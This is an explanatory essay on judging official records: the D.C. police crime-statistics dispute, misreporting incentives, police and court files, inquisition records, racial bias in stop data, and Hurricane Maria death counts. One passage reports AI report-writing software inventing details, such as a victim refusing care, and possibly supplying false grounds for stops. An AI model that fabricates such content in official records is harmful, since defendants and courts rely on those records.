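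The department accepted all five recommendations, including a new review unit, but refused one part, a regular comparison of emergency calls with the reports that followed. It said that call operators do not know the D.C. Code and that categories naturally change once an officer arrives. The inspectors asked it to reconsider. They seem to be right, since the audit in England and Wales made the same kind of comparison, and no other check under discussion could find a crime that has no report.

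### Pressure on commanders

In the early 1990s the New York police introduced CompStat, a management system in which senior officers use current crime figures to direct patrols and hold local commanders to account for the results. Washington adopted parts of it from 2002. CompStat's weakness is that commanders answer for numbers their own subordinates produce, so they have a reason to prefer some mistakes to others. New York commissioned an outside review of its crime reporting after whistleblowers complained, and the review committee published its findings in 2013.

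The FBI offers little protection against this. In Mother Jones' *Just Like in "The Wire," Real FBI Crime Stats Are "Juked"* (2012), an FBI spokesman explained that the bureau "relies on the integrity of reporting agencies" because participation is voluntary. City and FBI figures are therefore not independent sources. Comparing them can still be useful, because an assault relabelled as less serious under the D.C. Code may still count as serious under FBI definitions, but only if the police report's narrative is still accurate.

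*Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff, describes the pressure in Washington under Pamela Smith, who was police chief until the end of 2025. The staff interviewed eight current and suspended district commanders, identified only by letter. Earlier chiefs had held one crime briefing a week, but Smith held five, two in person and three by video. Commander E recalled having to stand up first after about 13 robberies in a day, and feeling like the culprit.

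Two accounts show how the choice of category affects crime figures. Commander A reported a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon, which appears in the public figures. An executive assistant chief decided that it was "endangerment with a firearm", a recently created offence that does not appear there, and Commander A went along with it. Commander B kept finding reports in which someone had come home to an open door and a missing television. Officers had classed these as unlawful entry and theft, so they were not counted as burglaries.

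This is good evidence that downgrading happened, because it is first-hand and specific, and Commander A was describing a decision they had accepted themselves. It is poor evidence of how widespread downgrading was, because the staff counted no altered reports. Some of these witnesses also had reason to resent the chief, who had humiliated them in front of colleagues. The staff acknowledge that they still need to find out "to what extent" officials suppressed serious crimes. The committee was less cautious in its press release, *Oversight Committee Releases Bombshell Report* (2025), which says that the chief "Deliberately Manipulated Crime Data".

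### The other investigations

Five days later the committee's Democratic staff published their own account of the same eight interviews, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). Commander D reports no pressure to downgrade crimes, and Commander F answers "no" when asked about indirect pressure to use the new categories. Four commanders describe the daily figures as accurate or a good guide. Commander D thinks most endangerment cases would previously have counted as unlawful discharge of a gun, a lesser offence, in which case the new category removed few cases from the public count.

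The Democratic staff overstate the testimony when they write that the commanders "consistently testified" to feeling no such pressure, because Commander A plainly testified to feeling it. The majority staff err the other way by leaving out the denials. Nobody outside the committee can check the balance of the testimony, because the majority has not published the transcripts. Both reports draw on the same interviews, so a point that appears in both still has only one source.

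The quotations that the Republican and Democratic staff cite conflict less than their conclusions do. According to the Democratic staff, all eight commanders said that crime had fallen since 2023. Commander A, the Republicans' most useful witness on downgrading, said, "We are nowhere near where we were in 2023." Police can undercount assaults in a year when assaults really are falling. The Republican staff were mainly asking whether police reported the level of crime honestly, and the Democratic staff whether crime had really fallen.

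Each side had an obvious interest in its answer, because high crime would justify the president's intervention and low crime would support the city's right to govern itself. The Democratic staff also point out that Trump and his officials quoted the same police figures to claim credit for a fall in crime.

In August 2025, before her office had finished its investigation, Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for the District of Columbia, said she could guarantee that 25 to 30% of the city's crime was "not even being reported", according to PolitiFact. In December she announced that her office had reviewed nearly 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. According to *DC police accused of manipulating crime stats* (Sinkewicz, 2025), she concluded that misclassification had made crime look "artificially lower". She also decided that the conduct was not criminal, a decision that deserves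 extra weight because a prosecution would have suited her earlier position. The Fox News headline referred to "thousands of misclassified cases", but nearly 6,000 is the number of reports her office reviewed.

A draft of her office's findings leaked. FOX 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'* relays a Washington Post account of the draft, which describes both errors and deliberate downgrading. Witnesses date some of it to the years before Smith. The House Oversight Democrats take some counts from the same draft. Reviewers found six reports wrongly classed as endangerment with a firearm, though none of these should have been classed as assault with a dangerous weapon. They also found ten reports classed as aggravated assault that should have been classed as assault with a dangerous weapon.

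The police recorded 162 assaults with a dangerous weapon in roughly the first twelve weeks of 2025, which suggests about 700 in a year. Ten more would add only 1 to 2%. But the Democratic staff chose which counts to quote, and those counts cover only two of the possible ways of downgrading. Thefts and burglaries may account for most of the misclassified reports.

There is some evidence that police downgraded thefts. The Washington Examiner's *MPD removes top officials in department restructuring* repeats an accusation that one commander had 390 thefts reclassified as "taking property without right", a misdemeanour. Charlotte Djossou, a former sergeant, sued the department in 2020, claiming that superiors punished her for objecting to the same kind of relabelling, and the city settled. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, reviewed emails, depositions and call transcripts from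 the case and reported that senior officers had told subordinates to downgrade thefts, knife attacks and other assaults. Documents written at the time are stronger evidence than later recollection, though the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing. The documents also make it harder to blame the whole fall in crime on Smith. If officers were already downgrading crimes before she took over, the practice could have lowered the trend only if it increased.

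The police department's position changed the most. In August 2025 the mayor said a review had traced the problem to a single district commander, who denied altering anything (Police1, 2025). The department later placed another district commander and an assistant chief on leave during an internal investigation (Washington Examiner). By May 2026 the department had produced a report, and the mayor was promising to look at "systematic problems" as well as individual ones (The Washington Times, 2026). Smith, who has said she would never compromise her integrity "for a few crime numbers", did not speak to the investigators.

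When city officials admit to wider problems than they did a year earlier, the problems are probably real. The department may still prefer to blame a few senior officers rather than the way it ran its briefings.

### One inspection, several headlines

Most people, and most language models with a search tool, will learn about the July 2026 inspection from news coverage. The Associated Press ran a story headlined *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, in which Gary Fields wrote that the inspection "did not indicate any fraud or intentionality" (Fields, 2026). The next day the Washington Examiner ran a story headlined *DC agency confirms police rigged crime stats the Left pinned against Trump* (Crozier, 2026).

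The headline is wrong. The inspectors did not test whether anyone had rigged the figures, so they could not confirm it. In its summary line for the story, the Examiner makes the milder claim that the inspection "casts further doubt on the data". Within an hour the paper published a second article on the inspection with an accurate headline, *Poor controls, old policies, and 'systemic breakdown'* (2026).

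The opposite mistake is harder to notice. The local broadcaster WTOP News (2026) carried the AP story with a summary line stating that the inspection had found "no evidence of intentional manipulation". A reader will take this to mean that the inspectors looked for manipulation and found none. The AP's wording is more accurate but still a little too favorable to the police. The inspectors record, in their observations on the department's culture, that interviewees described supervisors influencing classifications to match "anticipated or desired crime trends". This is testimony about intent, although the inspectors did not investigate it or make it a finding.

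A model that counts headlines would find one article supporting the claim of rigging and two disputing it, and might report that sources disagree. But all three articles describe the same document, and anyone can settle the disagreement by reading its page on scope and limitations.

### A careful answer

Someone who asks a language model whether the Washington police faked their crime figures should get an answer roughly like this:

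> To some extent, yes, but nobody has published a reliable measure of how much. Police commanders told congressional staff that superiors had pushed serious offences into categories the city does not publish. Federal prosecutors concluded that misclassification had made crime look lower than it was, though they brought no charges. The department also investigated its own staff and removed several senior officials. Violent crime probably did fall after 2023, since homicide, which is hard to relabel, declined, and even commanders who complained of pressure said violent crime had fallen. It is less clear how far assaults, burglaries and thefts fell, because the accusations concern those offences. The inspector general's report of July 2026 found weak safeguards but did not check past figures, so it neither confirms nor rules out manipulation.

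Each claim in the answer has its own level of confidence, which a single trust score for "D.C. police data" could not provide. The answer leaves out the two homicide totals because they differ due to counting rules, and mentioning them next to an accusation of faking would suggest a connection that nobody has shown. If the user asks only whether the inspector general confirmed that police rigged the figures, the answer is no, with one sentence on what the inspectors examined.

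New evidence could change parts of this assessment. A full count of the downgraded reports might show that most were thefts, which would barely change the violent-crime trend. An outside reviewer could also reread random samples of reports from before and after Smith became chief. If the share of wrongly downgraded reports was the same in both samples, the fall in crime would look more credible, but the department's record-keeping would look worse.

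### When officials report too much crime

Everyone in the Washington dispute assumed that police under pressure would report too little crime. In *Juking the Stats*, Gibilisco and Horz (2026) study police misreporting more generally, using game theory, the mathematics of decisions by people who take each other's choices into account. In their model, an offender may commit a crime, and an enforcer, such as a police chief, chooses how much effort to put in and then how to report the outcome. The enforcer may misreport because of what the report signals to others. Gibilisco and Horz work out when the enforcer underreports crime and when they overreport it. They also show that the same conditions can produce more than one stable pattern of behaviour, so an analyst who knows only a police force's incentives cannot deduce its error model.

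The direction of the error plausibly depends on how the audience interprets the number. A mayor who sees robberies fall will credit the police, which rewards a chief for reporting fewer. Drug cases are different, because a large seizure looks like good police work. In *Under Pressure?*, Travova (2023) studied drug cases registered by Russian police, whose superiors evaluated them on performance. She found signs that officers had raised the recorded quantity of drugs in some cases from just below the threshold for punishment to just above it. This error made crime look more serious than it was and harmed the people arrested.

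Gibilisco and Horz also find that stronger deterrents against manipulation can increase misreporting. A simpler example than theirs, with invented numbers, shows one way this could happen. Suppose a chief earns credit in proportion to the public's confidence that crime is low, up to 1 point when the public is certain. The chief loses 0.60 points for faking a low figure. Crime is low in 50 out of 100 years, and the chief reports those years honestly. In the other 50, the chief can report the truth and earn nothing, or fake a low figure.

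The chief will end up faking low reports in about 33 of the bad years. The public then sees 83 low reports, of which 50 are true, so the chief's benefit from a low report is 50/83, or 0.60, which equals the downside of faking one. If the chief faked more often, the public would believe low reports less, and the downside of faking would exceed the benefit.

Now the city starts auditing records, which raises the chief's loss from each faked report to 0.65. The chief responds partly by policing better, and crime is truly low in 65 years out of 100. This makes low reports more believable, so the chief can fake all 35 bad years and still gain 65/100, or 0.65, each time. The number of faked years rises from 33 to 35, and the public never hears about a bad year. The result depends on how much policing improves. With 60 good years instead of 65, the chief would fake about 32, slightly fewer than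 before the audits.

This means that tougher penalties alone may not make the figures more accurate. It doesn't count against the inspectors' recommendations in Washington, because a review unit that corrects categories changes the published figure directly, whatever the chief would prefer.

The model also implies that a policy's effect on reported crime will differ from its effect on actual crime, and can be larger or smaller. In Washington, the federal intervention and the scrutiny of police records began at almost the same time, so a comparison of police figures before and after August 2025 mixes their effects.

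The Metropolitan Police Department's *2026 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2026) lists 225 assaults with a dangerous weapon by 24 March 2026, compared with 162 by the same date in 2025, a rise of 39%. Over the same period, robberies fell by 28% and homicides fell from 31 to 11. Assaults may really have risen, but officers may also have stopped recording some of them under less serious categories once investigators started reading their reports.

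If the true number of assaults had stayed level and the recorded rise came only from relabelling, the police would have had to keep 28% of assaults out of the count in early 2025 and none in early 2026. If assaults had fallen as much as robberies did, the share kept out in early 2025 would have been 48%. Both shares are far larger than the ten misclassified assaults in the leaked draft would suggest, so at least part of the rise is probably real. The department describes these figures as preliminary, and any later revision of those for early 2025 would be a better guide than either calculation.

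## Police reports and court files as evidence

Changing an assault's category alters one field in a case file. The rest of the file, which usually matters more to the people named in it, holds the officer's account, the witness statements, the charge and sometimes a guilty plea. Ferguson (2025) writes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official account of an incident. It influences whether a judge detains a suspect before trial, what plea deal a prosecutor offers and how lawyers argue the case.

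Each document in the file is excellent evidence of the step someone took by making it, but weaker evidence of the events that led to it.

| Document | Purpose | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's account of a stop | Justifying the stop | The reason the officer gave | What the person was doing |
| Charge | Starting a prosecution | What the prosecutor alleged, and when | Whether the allegation is true |
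| Guilty plea | Ending a case without a trial | The defendant's plea and its date | Whether the defendant did it |
| Acquittal | Deciding a case | The court's view that the proof fell short | The defendant's innocence |

An acquittal is weaker evidence of innocence when the court required more proof to convict. In *Carlo Ginzburg in Conversation with Filippo Barbera and Maurizio Catino*, Ginzburg, Barbera and Catino (2026) mention a medieval legal rule that required forty-four witnesses for a case against a cardinal. The lack of a case against a cardinal is therefore very poor evidence that he did nothing wrong.

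### Guilty pleas and exonerations

Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, and an innocent person can have a good reason to plead guilty. Suppose a woman has spent 20 days in jail on a drug charge. The prosecutor offers her a 30-day sentence if she pleads guilty today, and the laboratory needs another 60 days to test the powder. She goes home in 10 days if she pleads guilty and in 60 if she waits for the test to clear her.

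If 95% of guilty defendants and 60% of innocent ones accept such an offer (both figures are invented), a guilty plea multiplies the odds of guilt by 95/60, or about 1.6. A reader who was 90% sure of the defendant's guilt before the plea should be 93% sure after it. Nearly all of that confidence has to come from the other evidence, which here is an untested powder.

The National Registry of Exonerations' *Our New Online Home* (2025) reports that Monique Davis, of Houston, Texas, pleaded guilty to a drug offence in 2008 and was exonerated in 2025. A language model that summarises her file should write that she pleaded guilty in 2008, which is still true. A summary stating that she committed the offence would have been unreliable even before 2025.

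The Registry, which collects cases from across the United States, reported 147 exonerations for 2024 in its *April 2025 newsletter*. The equivalent count for 2025 was 97, the lowest in any of its annual reports since 2013, according to a passage that the blogger HL (2026) reproduces. The Registry expects to discover more cases from 2025, but it made each count in the spring after the year it covered, so late discoveries probably don't explain much of the drop.

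A wrongful conviction can be counted as an exoneration only after someone reopens the case, so fewer exonerations do not imply fewer wrongful convictions. Innocence organisations or prosecutors' review units took part in 93 of the exonerations in 2024, according to Forensic Magazine's *Report Records Nearly 150 Exonerations in 2024* (2025). New chief prosecutors had just won elections in Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, and the Registry was unsure whether this work would continue to grow. People with short sentences for minor offences are probably the least likely to have their cases re-examined, and a quick guilty plea is most tempting for them.

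### What an inquisitor wrote down

Historians have long worked with records written by officials who had more power over the accused than any modern prosecutor. Carlo Ginzburg found one such set in Friuli, in north-eastern Italy, where the Inquisition tried people who called themselves *benandanti*, or "those who go doing good". Ginzburg (2022) recalls in *Some Queries Addressed to Myself* that the inquisitors did not understand the word and kept asking what it meant. The accused answered that they had been born wrapped in a caul, a piece of the birth membrane, and that four times a year they had to go out in spirit, armed with fennel branches, to fight witches for the fertility of the fields.

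The inquisitors thought the *benandanti* must be witches themselves, and their questions and threats pushed the answers that way. After about fifty years, the *benandanti* were describing something close to the witches' sabbath the inquisitors had expected from the start.

The early answers are much better evidence than the late ones. People under threat may admit to a sabbath whether or not they believe in it, because they can tell from the question what answer is wanted, so the admission is very weak evidence. The early answers mention fennel, which no inquisitor would have suggested. Ginzburg concluded that these answers came from a deep layer of peasant culture. They are evidence of what the peasants believed, not of actual battles in the night. *The Night Battles*, a review of his book in the London Review of Books, observes that such information comes through particularly when the inquisitor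 is unsure what kind of heresy he is dealing with.

An unexpected detail can also be a notary's mistake or something a frightened person made up. The *benandanti* testimony is convincing because one defendant after another gave the same odd answer.

Ginzburg is equally wary of a file that confirms what its reader hoped to find. As a student he read the trial of Chiara Signorini, a peasant accused of bewitching the landlady who had driven her off her farm. The case fitted his theory that witchcraft was a crude form of class struggle, and he told Barbera and Catino that he was disappointed to find confirmation so quickly. He became more interested when he read Signorini's claim that the Madonna had appeared to her and told her to bewitch the landlady. Signorini later accepted the inquisitor's suggestion that her visitor had been the devil, but she denied ever having attended a sabbath.

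The written record may also omit questions that witnesses were asked. *Hearing Voices*, a 2022 article by David Zbíral and Robert Shaw, quotes a medieval instruction to ask as many questions as the truth requires but to write down only the parts that seem to express it best. The stated reason is that witnesses' statements would hardly agree if too many questions were written down. Agreement among ten depositions may therefore be a result of the notary's editing.

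Notaries often translated what witnesses told them into Latin. A word in the local language is not necessarily the witness's own, since Zbíral and Shaw point out that the notary may have used it for lack of a Latin expression, or simply out of boredom. Nor does a lack of standard phrases necessarily make a record reliable. Historians often call the register of the inquisitor Jacques Fournier exceptional because it is less formulaic than others. Zbíral, Kotzé and Shaw (2024), in *How formulaic are inquisition records*, note that this has become a sign of reliability, "deservedly or not", but it may only mean that Fournier's notaries wrote more down.

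Zbíral, Sikk and Shaw (2025), in *Bridging Digital History Methods and Source Criticism*, propose recording the circumstances of each statement as data. They recorded every clause of a trial from 1234 or 1235, including which witness it came from, whether it was hearsay, and whether the notary had shortened the answer to "said the same as" an earlier witness. Testimony that seemed to rest on hearsay often appeared in chains of these shortened answers, so a researcher who counted each witness in a chain separately could be counting one rumour several times.

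The same data can protect against false findings. Men may seem better connected than women in a network of heretics because most witnesses were men and men talk more about men. Adding the witness's sex to the statistical model tests for this. Missing files are harder to deal with. Only 195 of the 455 depositions from an inquisition at Stettin in 1393 and 1394 survive. The surviving depositions suggested that the inquisitor did little to follow up new names, and Zbíral and colleagues checked this by simulating the lost ones from patterns in the rest.

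They also had a language model sort clauses from heresy trial records. In one prompt, they asked the model whether a clause presented its action as real and whether it belonged to the testimony or to the trial itself. The first question was needed because many clauses in these files are questions or hypotheticals. Depending on the task, 70% to 84% of the items the model returned were correct, and it found 62% to 78% of the items it should have found. Five medieval historians doing this kind of work agreed with one another 69% to 95% of the time.

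### People who never get a file

Inquisitors questioned only the people they could reach, and police records have the same limitation. A record of a street stop begins when an officer stops someone, so it omits the people the officer saw and ignored.

In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020), Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo showed how this can hide discrimination. Suppose police see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black pedestrians, and the two groups behave identically. In each group, 100 people do something serious, and officers stop all of them. Another 100 in each group do something ambiguous, and officers stop only the Black pedestrians.

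| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for serious conduct | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 30 | 40 |
| Stops for ambiguous conduct | 0 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 0 | 10 |
| Force per 100 recorded stops | 30 | 25 |
| Force per 1,000 people seen | 30 | 50 |

Police use force more often on Black people than on white people in comparable situations, and far more often overall, yet stop records show less frequent force against the Black people they stop. This is because police make extra stops of Black people that rarely lead to force, which lowers the rate per stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo proved that when officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, the records alone cannot give the true effect of race on the use of force without strong, untestable assumptions. They could still calculate a range for the effect, given an outside estimate of how many stops of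 minority civilians would not have happened if the civilians had been white.

Johann Gaebler and colleagues replied in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2022) that records can still answer the narrower question of whether a later decision was fair, given that the earlier one took place. They can do so if they contain enough detail about each case for a researcher to compare similar cases. In the table, comparing only the serious stops gives 30% against 40%, which is the right answer for that decision.

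The reply is convincing when applied to prosecutors, who decide largely from a file that a researcher can also read. It is weaker when applied to a street officer, who writes the record afterwards and may describe an ambiguous gesture as a threatening one. If the officers in the example recorded all 200 stops of Black pedestrians as serious, the comparison would again give 30% against 25%.

Han, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems*, blame the dispute on something missing from both sides' models, namely whether the person had committed a crime. They also start the chain earlier, because most of the incidents in their data reached the police through emergency calls:

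chance of police action = chance that someone reports the person × chance that police stop the person and act, given a report

Both chances may depend on race, the circumstances and whether there was a crime. Since the data do not show whether there was a crime, Han and colleagues assume that people in the same circumstances are equally likely to commit one, whatever their race.

In New York, Han and colleagues' test pointed to bias against Black and Hispanic people, which police behaviour could explain. In New Orleans it pointed to bias against white people, which they suggest may be because the public there over-reports incidents involving minorities. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that callers report 40 white people and police act against 16 of them. Callers also report 80 Black people, half of whom have done nothing wrong, and police act against 20. Police have then acted on 40% of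 the reports about white people and 25% of those about Black people, even though they acted against more Black people.

This explanation is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if police took less interest in reports about Black residents. The assumption about crime is also hard to check, because researchers observe only some of the circumstances. Still, the New Orleans result is a good reason to ask who called the police before interpreting how the police responded.

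### A model that judges police stops

In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi used language models to judge whether police stops were legal. To stop someone under American law, an officer needs reasonable and articulable suspicion, meaning specific facts that the officer can state. In one large American city, officers wrote a short narrative for each of about a million pedestrian stops between 2012 and 2023. After a lawsuit, the plaintiffs' lawyers read a random sample and decided whether each narrative gave adequate grounds. They rejected one that described a male "acting suspiciously" in front of a high school, but accepted one about a group blocking the doorway of a Chinese food store.

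Abrams and Choi took 41,332 of these decisions and used most of them to fine-tune several models, meaning they trained existing models further on examples of one task. They tested the models on decisions they had held back.

| Who judged the stops | Agreement with the plaintiffs' lawyers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | 87.9% |
| Lawyer for the city (separate sample of 1,311 stops) | 87.0% |
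| GPT-5.2, with detailed instructions only | 81.5% |
| Law student with training | 77.0% |

The lawyers found 80.3% of stops legal, so a program that always answered "legal" would score about 80%. GPT-5.2 hardly improved on that, while the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 roughly halved the errors. The fine-tuned model was also well calibrated. On the 85% of stops where it was most confident, its answers matched the lawyers' 95% of the time. The lawyers for the two sides agreed with each other on about 96% of the eighth of stops where the model was most confident, but on only 65% of the eighth where it was least confident.

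The 90.1% measures how well the model predicts what one side's lawyers will conclude from a paragraph written by the officer. Neither the model nor the lawyers saw the stop. Suppose 30 of 100 stops had no real grounds, and officers gave an adequate but false reason for 10 of those. The lawyers would reject 20 stops. A model that agreed with them every time would score 100% but miss a third of the illegal stops.

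Abrams and Choi give reasons to think this weakness is modest. An officer who cannot explain a stop has broken the rule anyway. Officers had little reason to lie, since illegal stops rarely had consequences, and the department checked narratives against body-camera footage for most of the period. About a fifth of the narratives failed, which suggests that officers were not trying hard to pass.

These are fair points about the past, but they would be weaker if a police department started using the model to discipline officers, because officers would soon learn which sentences it accepts.

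The method has one advantage over comparing how often police use force. If the ambiguous stops in the earlier example were illegal and officers described them honestly, a lawyer would notice, and the stops would count against the police instead of lowering the measured rate of force. Abrams and Choi applied the model to all the stops and estimated that those of non-Hispanic Black men were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be illegal than those of non-Hispanic white men. They think the true gap may be larger, because a biased officer may describe Black suspects less favourably. The estimate covers only stops that officers made and recorded.

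### Sorting files instead of judging them

A project in California uses language models for a more modest task. A 2018 state law entitles the public to request files on police misconduct and serious uses of force. A coalition of journalists, lawyers and researchers sends requests to nearly 700 agencies, and its searchable database went online in August 2025. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025) describes how the group, a nonprofit in the coalition, handled more than a million pages.

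The files arrived without usable labels. Language models extracted names, dates, places and types of force, then grouped documents that seemed to concern the same event, such as a police report, an internal investigation and a coroner's report. The grouping produced more than 15,000 incidents. People read a sample of the original files and noted the correct answers, and the team revised the system until it met their standard. HRDAG's shorter account, *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible*, says the grouping was done under "continuous manual supervision".

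Knowing how officers write reports helps when searching them. For example, a keyword search for "pepper spray" returns thousands of files in which nobody used it, because officers list their standard equipment in nearly every report. The team had models summarise each incident and ranked the results by those summaries, which brings the relevant cases to the top.

HRDAG chose to make the extracted labels correct even if that meant leaving some out. This is sensible when a wrong label could lead to a false accusation against an officer, but it means that finding no taser incidents in a town doesn't show that there were none. The team also compared the files with state databases of deaths and injuries to find incidents that agencies had not disclosed.

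A person can check a date or a grouping against the page, but not a verdict on whether a stop was justified. Grouping can still mislead, because three documents about one incident are not necessarily three independent sources. For example, a coroner may have learned the circumstances of a death from the same officer who wrote the police report.

### When software writes the first draft

Police departments have begun to buy software that writes reports. The most ambitious products, such as Draft One from the police supplier Axon, use a language model to turn the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft. The officer fills in some blanks, edits the text and signs it. Because the officer and the program now produce the record together, a reader can no longer assume that the officer chose the words.

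Ferguson examines how the software may fill gaps in both the facts and the legal justification. The danger seems greatest in minor cases, where police investigate little and the report may be almost the only evidence when a defendant decides whether to plead guilty. A program trained on police reports will also have learned what adequate grounds for a stop look like. If it added such grounds to a report when the officer had none, a model like the one Abrams and Choi trained would accept the report.

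In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University generated police reports with three kinds of AI technology and found material errors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. In one assault case, the input indicated that nobody had taken the victim to a medical facility and gave no reason. The draft stated that the victim had refused to go. An officer might write the same thing for self-protection, but the AI may have produced it only because such sentences are common in police reports.

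The usual safeguard for AI-drafted reports is that the officer reads the draft. In a university exercise, researchers gave experienced officers reports containing planted errors, and the officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text, so results in a working department could be better, though they could also be worse at the end of a long shift. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, have described an otherwise excellent real report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene.

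In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) points out that Axon, which makes report-writing software, also sells Tasers, and that Motorola Solutions sells both a report-writing product and licence-plate readers. Both companies therefore have an interest in how reports describe their equipment. Vigilant, a plate-reader company that Motorola later bought, recommended in a training slide that officers leave the readers out of their reports where they could.

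Stanley doubts that any company is steering its software in this way yet, and he presents no case of it. The slide is good evidence of the motive, but outsiders know little about the instructions these products give their models. A fairly easy test would be to give a product pairs of recordings that differ only in whether the officer used a Taser or a baton, then compare the drafts.

Some states now require police to disclose the use of AI in reports. Under a 2025 Utah law, a report written partly by generative AI must carry a notice, and its author must certify that they have checked it. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring police to identify the program, keep the first draft for as long as the final report, and log who used the software and which recordings went into it. Readers learn from a notice only that a program may have written some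 of the words, whereas a defence lawyer who has the draft and the recording can find out which ones and whether anyone at the scene said them.

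## Administrative registries and the people missing from them

Administrative registries are official lists, such as those of births and deaths. They differ from crime counts in that a law attaches some benefit or duty to being listed. Parents register a birth so that the child can have a passport and a school place, and families register a death so that they can bury the body and settle the estate.

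The benefit or duty attached to a registry explains many of its errors. People try to get onto a list when they gain from it, and keep off it when they might lose something by being on it. Few people ask to come off a list if they gain nothing by leaving. Clerks check the fields that decide who gets paid or who inherits, and are less strict about the rest.

| Registry | Reason to be listed | Likely to be missing | Likely to stay on too long | Fields filled with care |
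|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Burial, inheritance | People whose bodies nobody finds | Hardly anyone | Name, age, sex, date |
| Residents | Health care, schools, voting | People with no right to stay | People who have moved abroad | Address, date of birth |
| Job seekers | Unemployment benefit | Jobless people who cannot claim | People with undeclared work | Dates, bank details |

A government can therefore lower registered unemployment by tightening the conditions for benefit, without anyone finding a job.

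### How a death gets its cause

Officials need to know who died and when before they can release a body and an estate. Statisticians also want to know the cause of death, which is a much less reliable part of the death certificate.

Physicians in Puerto Rico complete death certificates, but most have had no formal training in how to do so, according to George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, a study commissioned by the island's governor. The U.S. National Center for Health Statistics runs the certificates through algorithms that choose an underlying cause, the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death. Staff code about 15% by hand.

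An algorithm cannot recover what the doctor left off the death certificate. If the certificate lists only cardiac arrest, the final step in many different diseases, nobody can tell which disease the person had. Epidemiologists call an uninformative underlying cause like this a garbage code.

Fewer than one in a thousand of the Puerto Rican certificates lacked the person's age or sex, but about one in five listed an underlying cause, such as dizziness, from the least informative class of garbage codes. Garfinkel's clinic files had the same weakness. The share of certificates with these codes rose from 20.1% in the last four months of 2016 to 23.6% in the same months of 2017, after the hurricane. The researchers call this increase statistically significant in their detailed findings but write in the executive summary that the hurricane had no apparent effect on miscoding, so a person or language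 model that reads only the summary will miss the increase.

### The death toll of Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. The official death toll was 64 by the end of December and stayed there until August 2018.

A death counted toward Puerto Rico's official toll from Hurricane Maria only if someone certified that the hurricane had caused it. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, explain that the Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm each case. This meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending a medical examiner to it, on an island where the average household went 84 days without electricity. Some doctors told university interviewers that they hesitated to blame the hurricane because the judgement was subjective and they feared liability. When registry staff noticed that far more than the usual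 75 people a day were dying, they checked the death certificates and found that very few mentioned the storm.

Rivera and Rolke (2019) point out in *Modeling Excess Deaths After a Natural Disaster with Application to Hurricane Maria* that a family's eligibility for federal disaster aid also depended on the label. This gives families a reason to ask for the label and officials a reason to ask for proof.

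Researchers disagree about what the count of 64 covered. The university's team says it included only direct deaths, such as those from drowning or being hit by debris, while Rivera and Rolke write that it included indirect deaths too. Both may be partly right. The federal definition covers deaths from a loss of medical care, but doctors who had never heard of the guidelines would seldom have certified such deaths as disaster-related.

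Statisticians can avoid the question of cause by estimating excess deaths:

excess deaths = registered deaths − deaths expected without the hurricane

This method uses the date of death, which the registry records well, and ignores the cause. It cannot identify the victims. Spagat and van Weezel (2020), in *Excess deaths and Hurricane María*, give the example of a man who dies of a heart attack before reaching hospital during a shortage of ambulance drivers. Nobody can say whether he would otherwise have lived, but if such deaths become more common, the total number of deaths will rise.

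The simplest estimate of excess deaths subtracts the average for earlier years from the number registered. By the monthly totals that Spagat and van Weezel list, Puerto Rico registered 11,459 deaths from September to December 2017, compared with an average of 9,928 in the same months of 2010 to 2016. The difference is 1,531, or 24 times the official toll. The published estimates use more elaborate baselines. Two of them are in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, by the university's team (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018).

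| Estimate | Period | Method | Excess deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spagat and van Weezel | Sept–Oct 2017 | Monthly deaths against the 2010–2016 pattern | 910 | 440–1,390 |
| Rivera and Rolke | 20 Sept–31 Dec 2017 | Daily deaths since 2015, adjusted for migration | 1,318 | 1,069–1,568 |
| George Washington University | Sept–Dec 2017 | Monthly deaths since 2010, adjusted for migration | 2,098 | 1,872–2,315 |
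| Kishore and colleagues | 20 Sept–31 Dec 2017 | Survey of 3,299 households | 4,645 | 793–8,498 |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, census population | Sept 2017–Feb 2018 | Monthly deaths, ignoring the exodus | 1,191 | 836–1,544 |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, displaced population | Sept 2017–Feb 2018 | Same deaths, adjusted for migration | 2,975 | 2,658–3,290 |

In *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths*, Alexis Santos-Lozada and Jeffrey Howard estimated 1,085 excess deaths from preliminary counts through October. With counts through December, they estimated 1,139, according to Science News' *Hurricane Maria’s death toll in Puerto Rico topped 1,100*.

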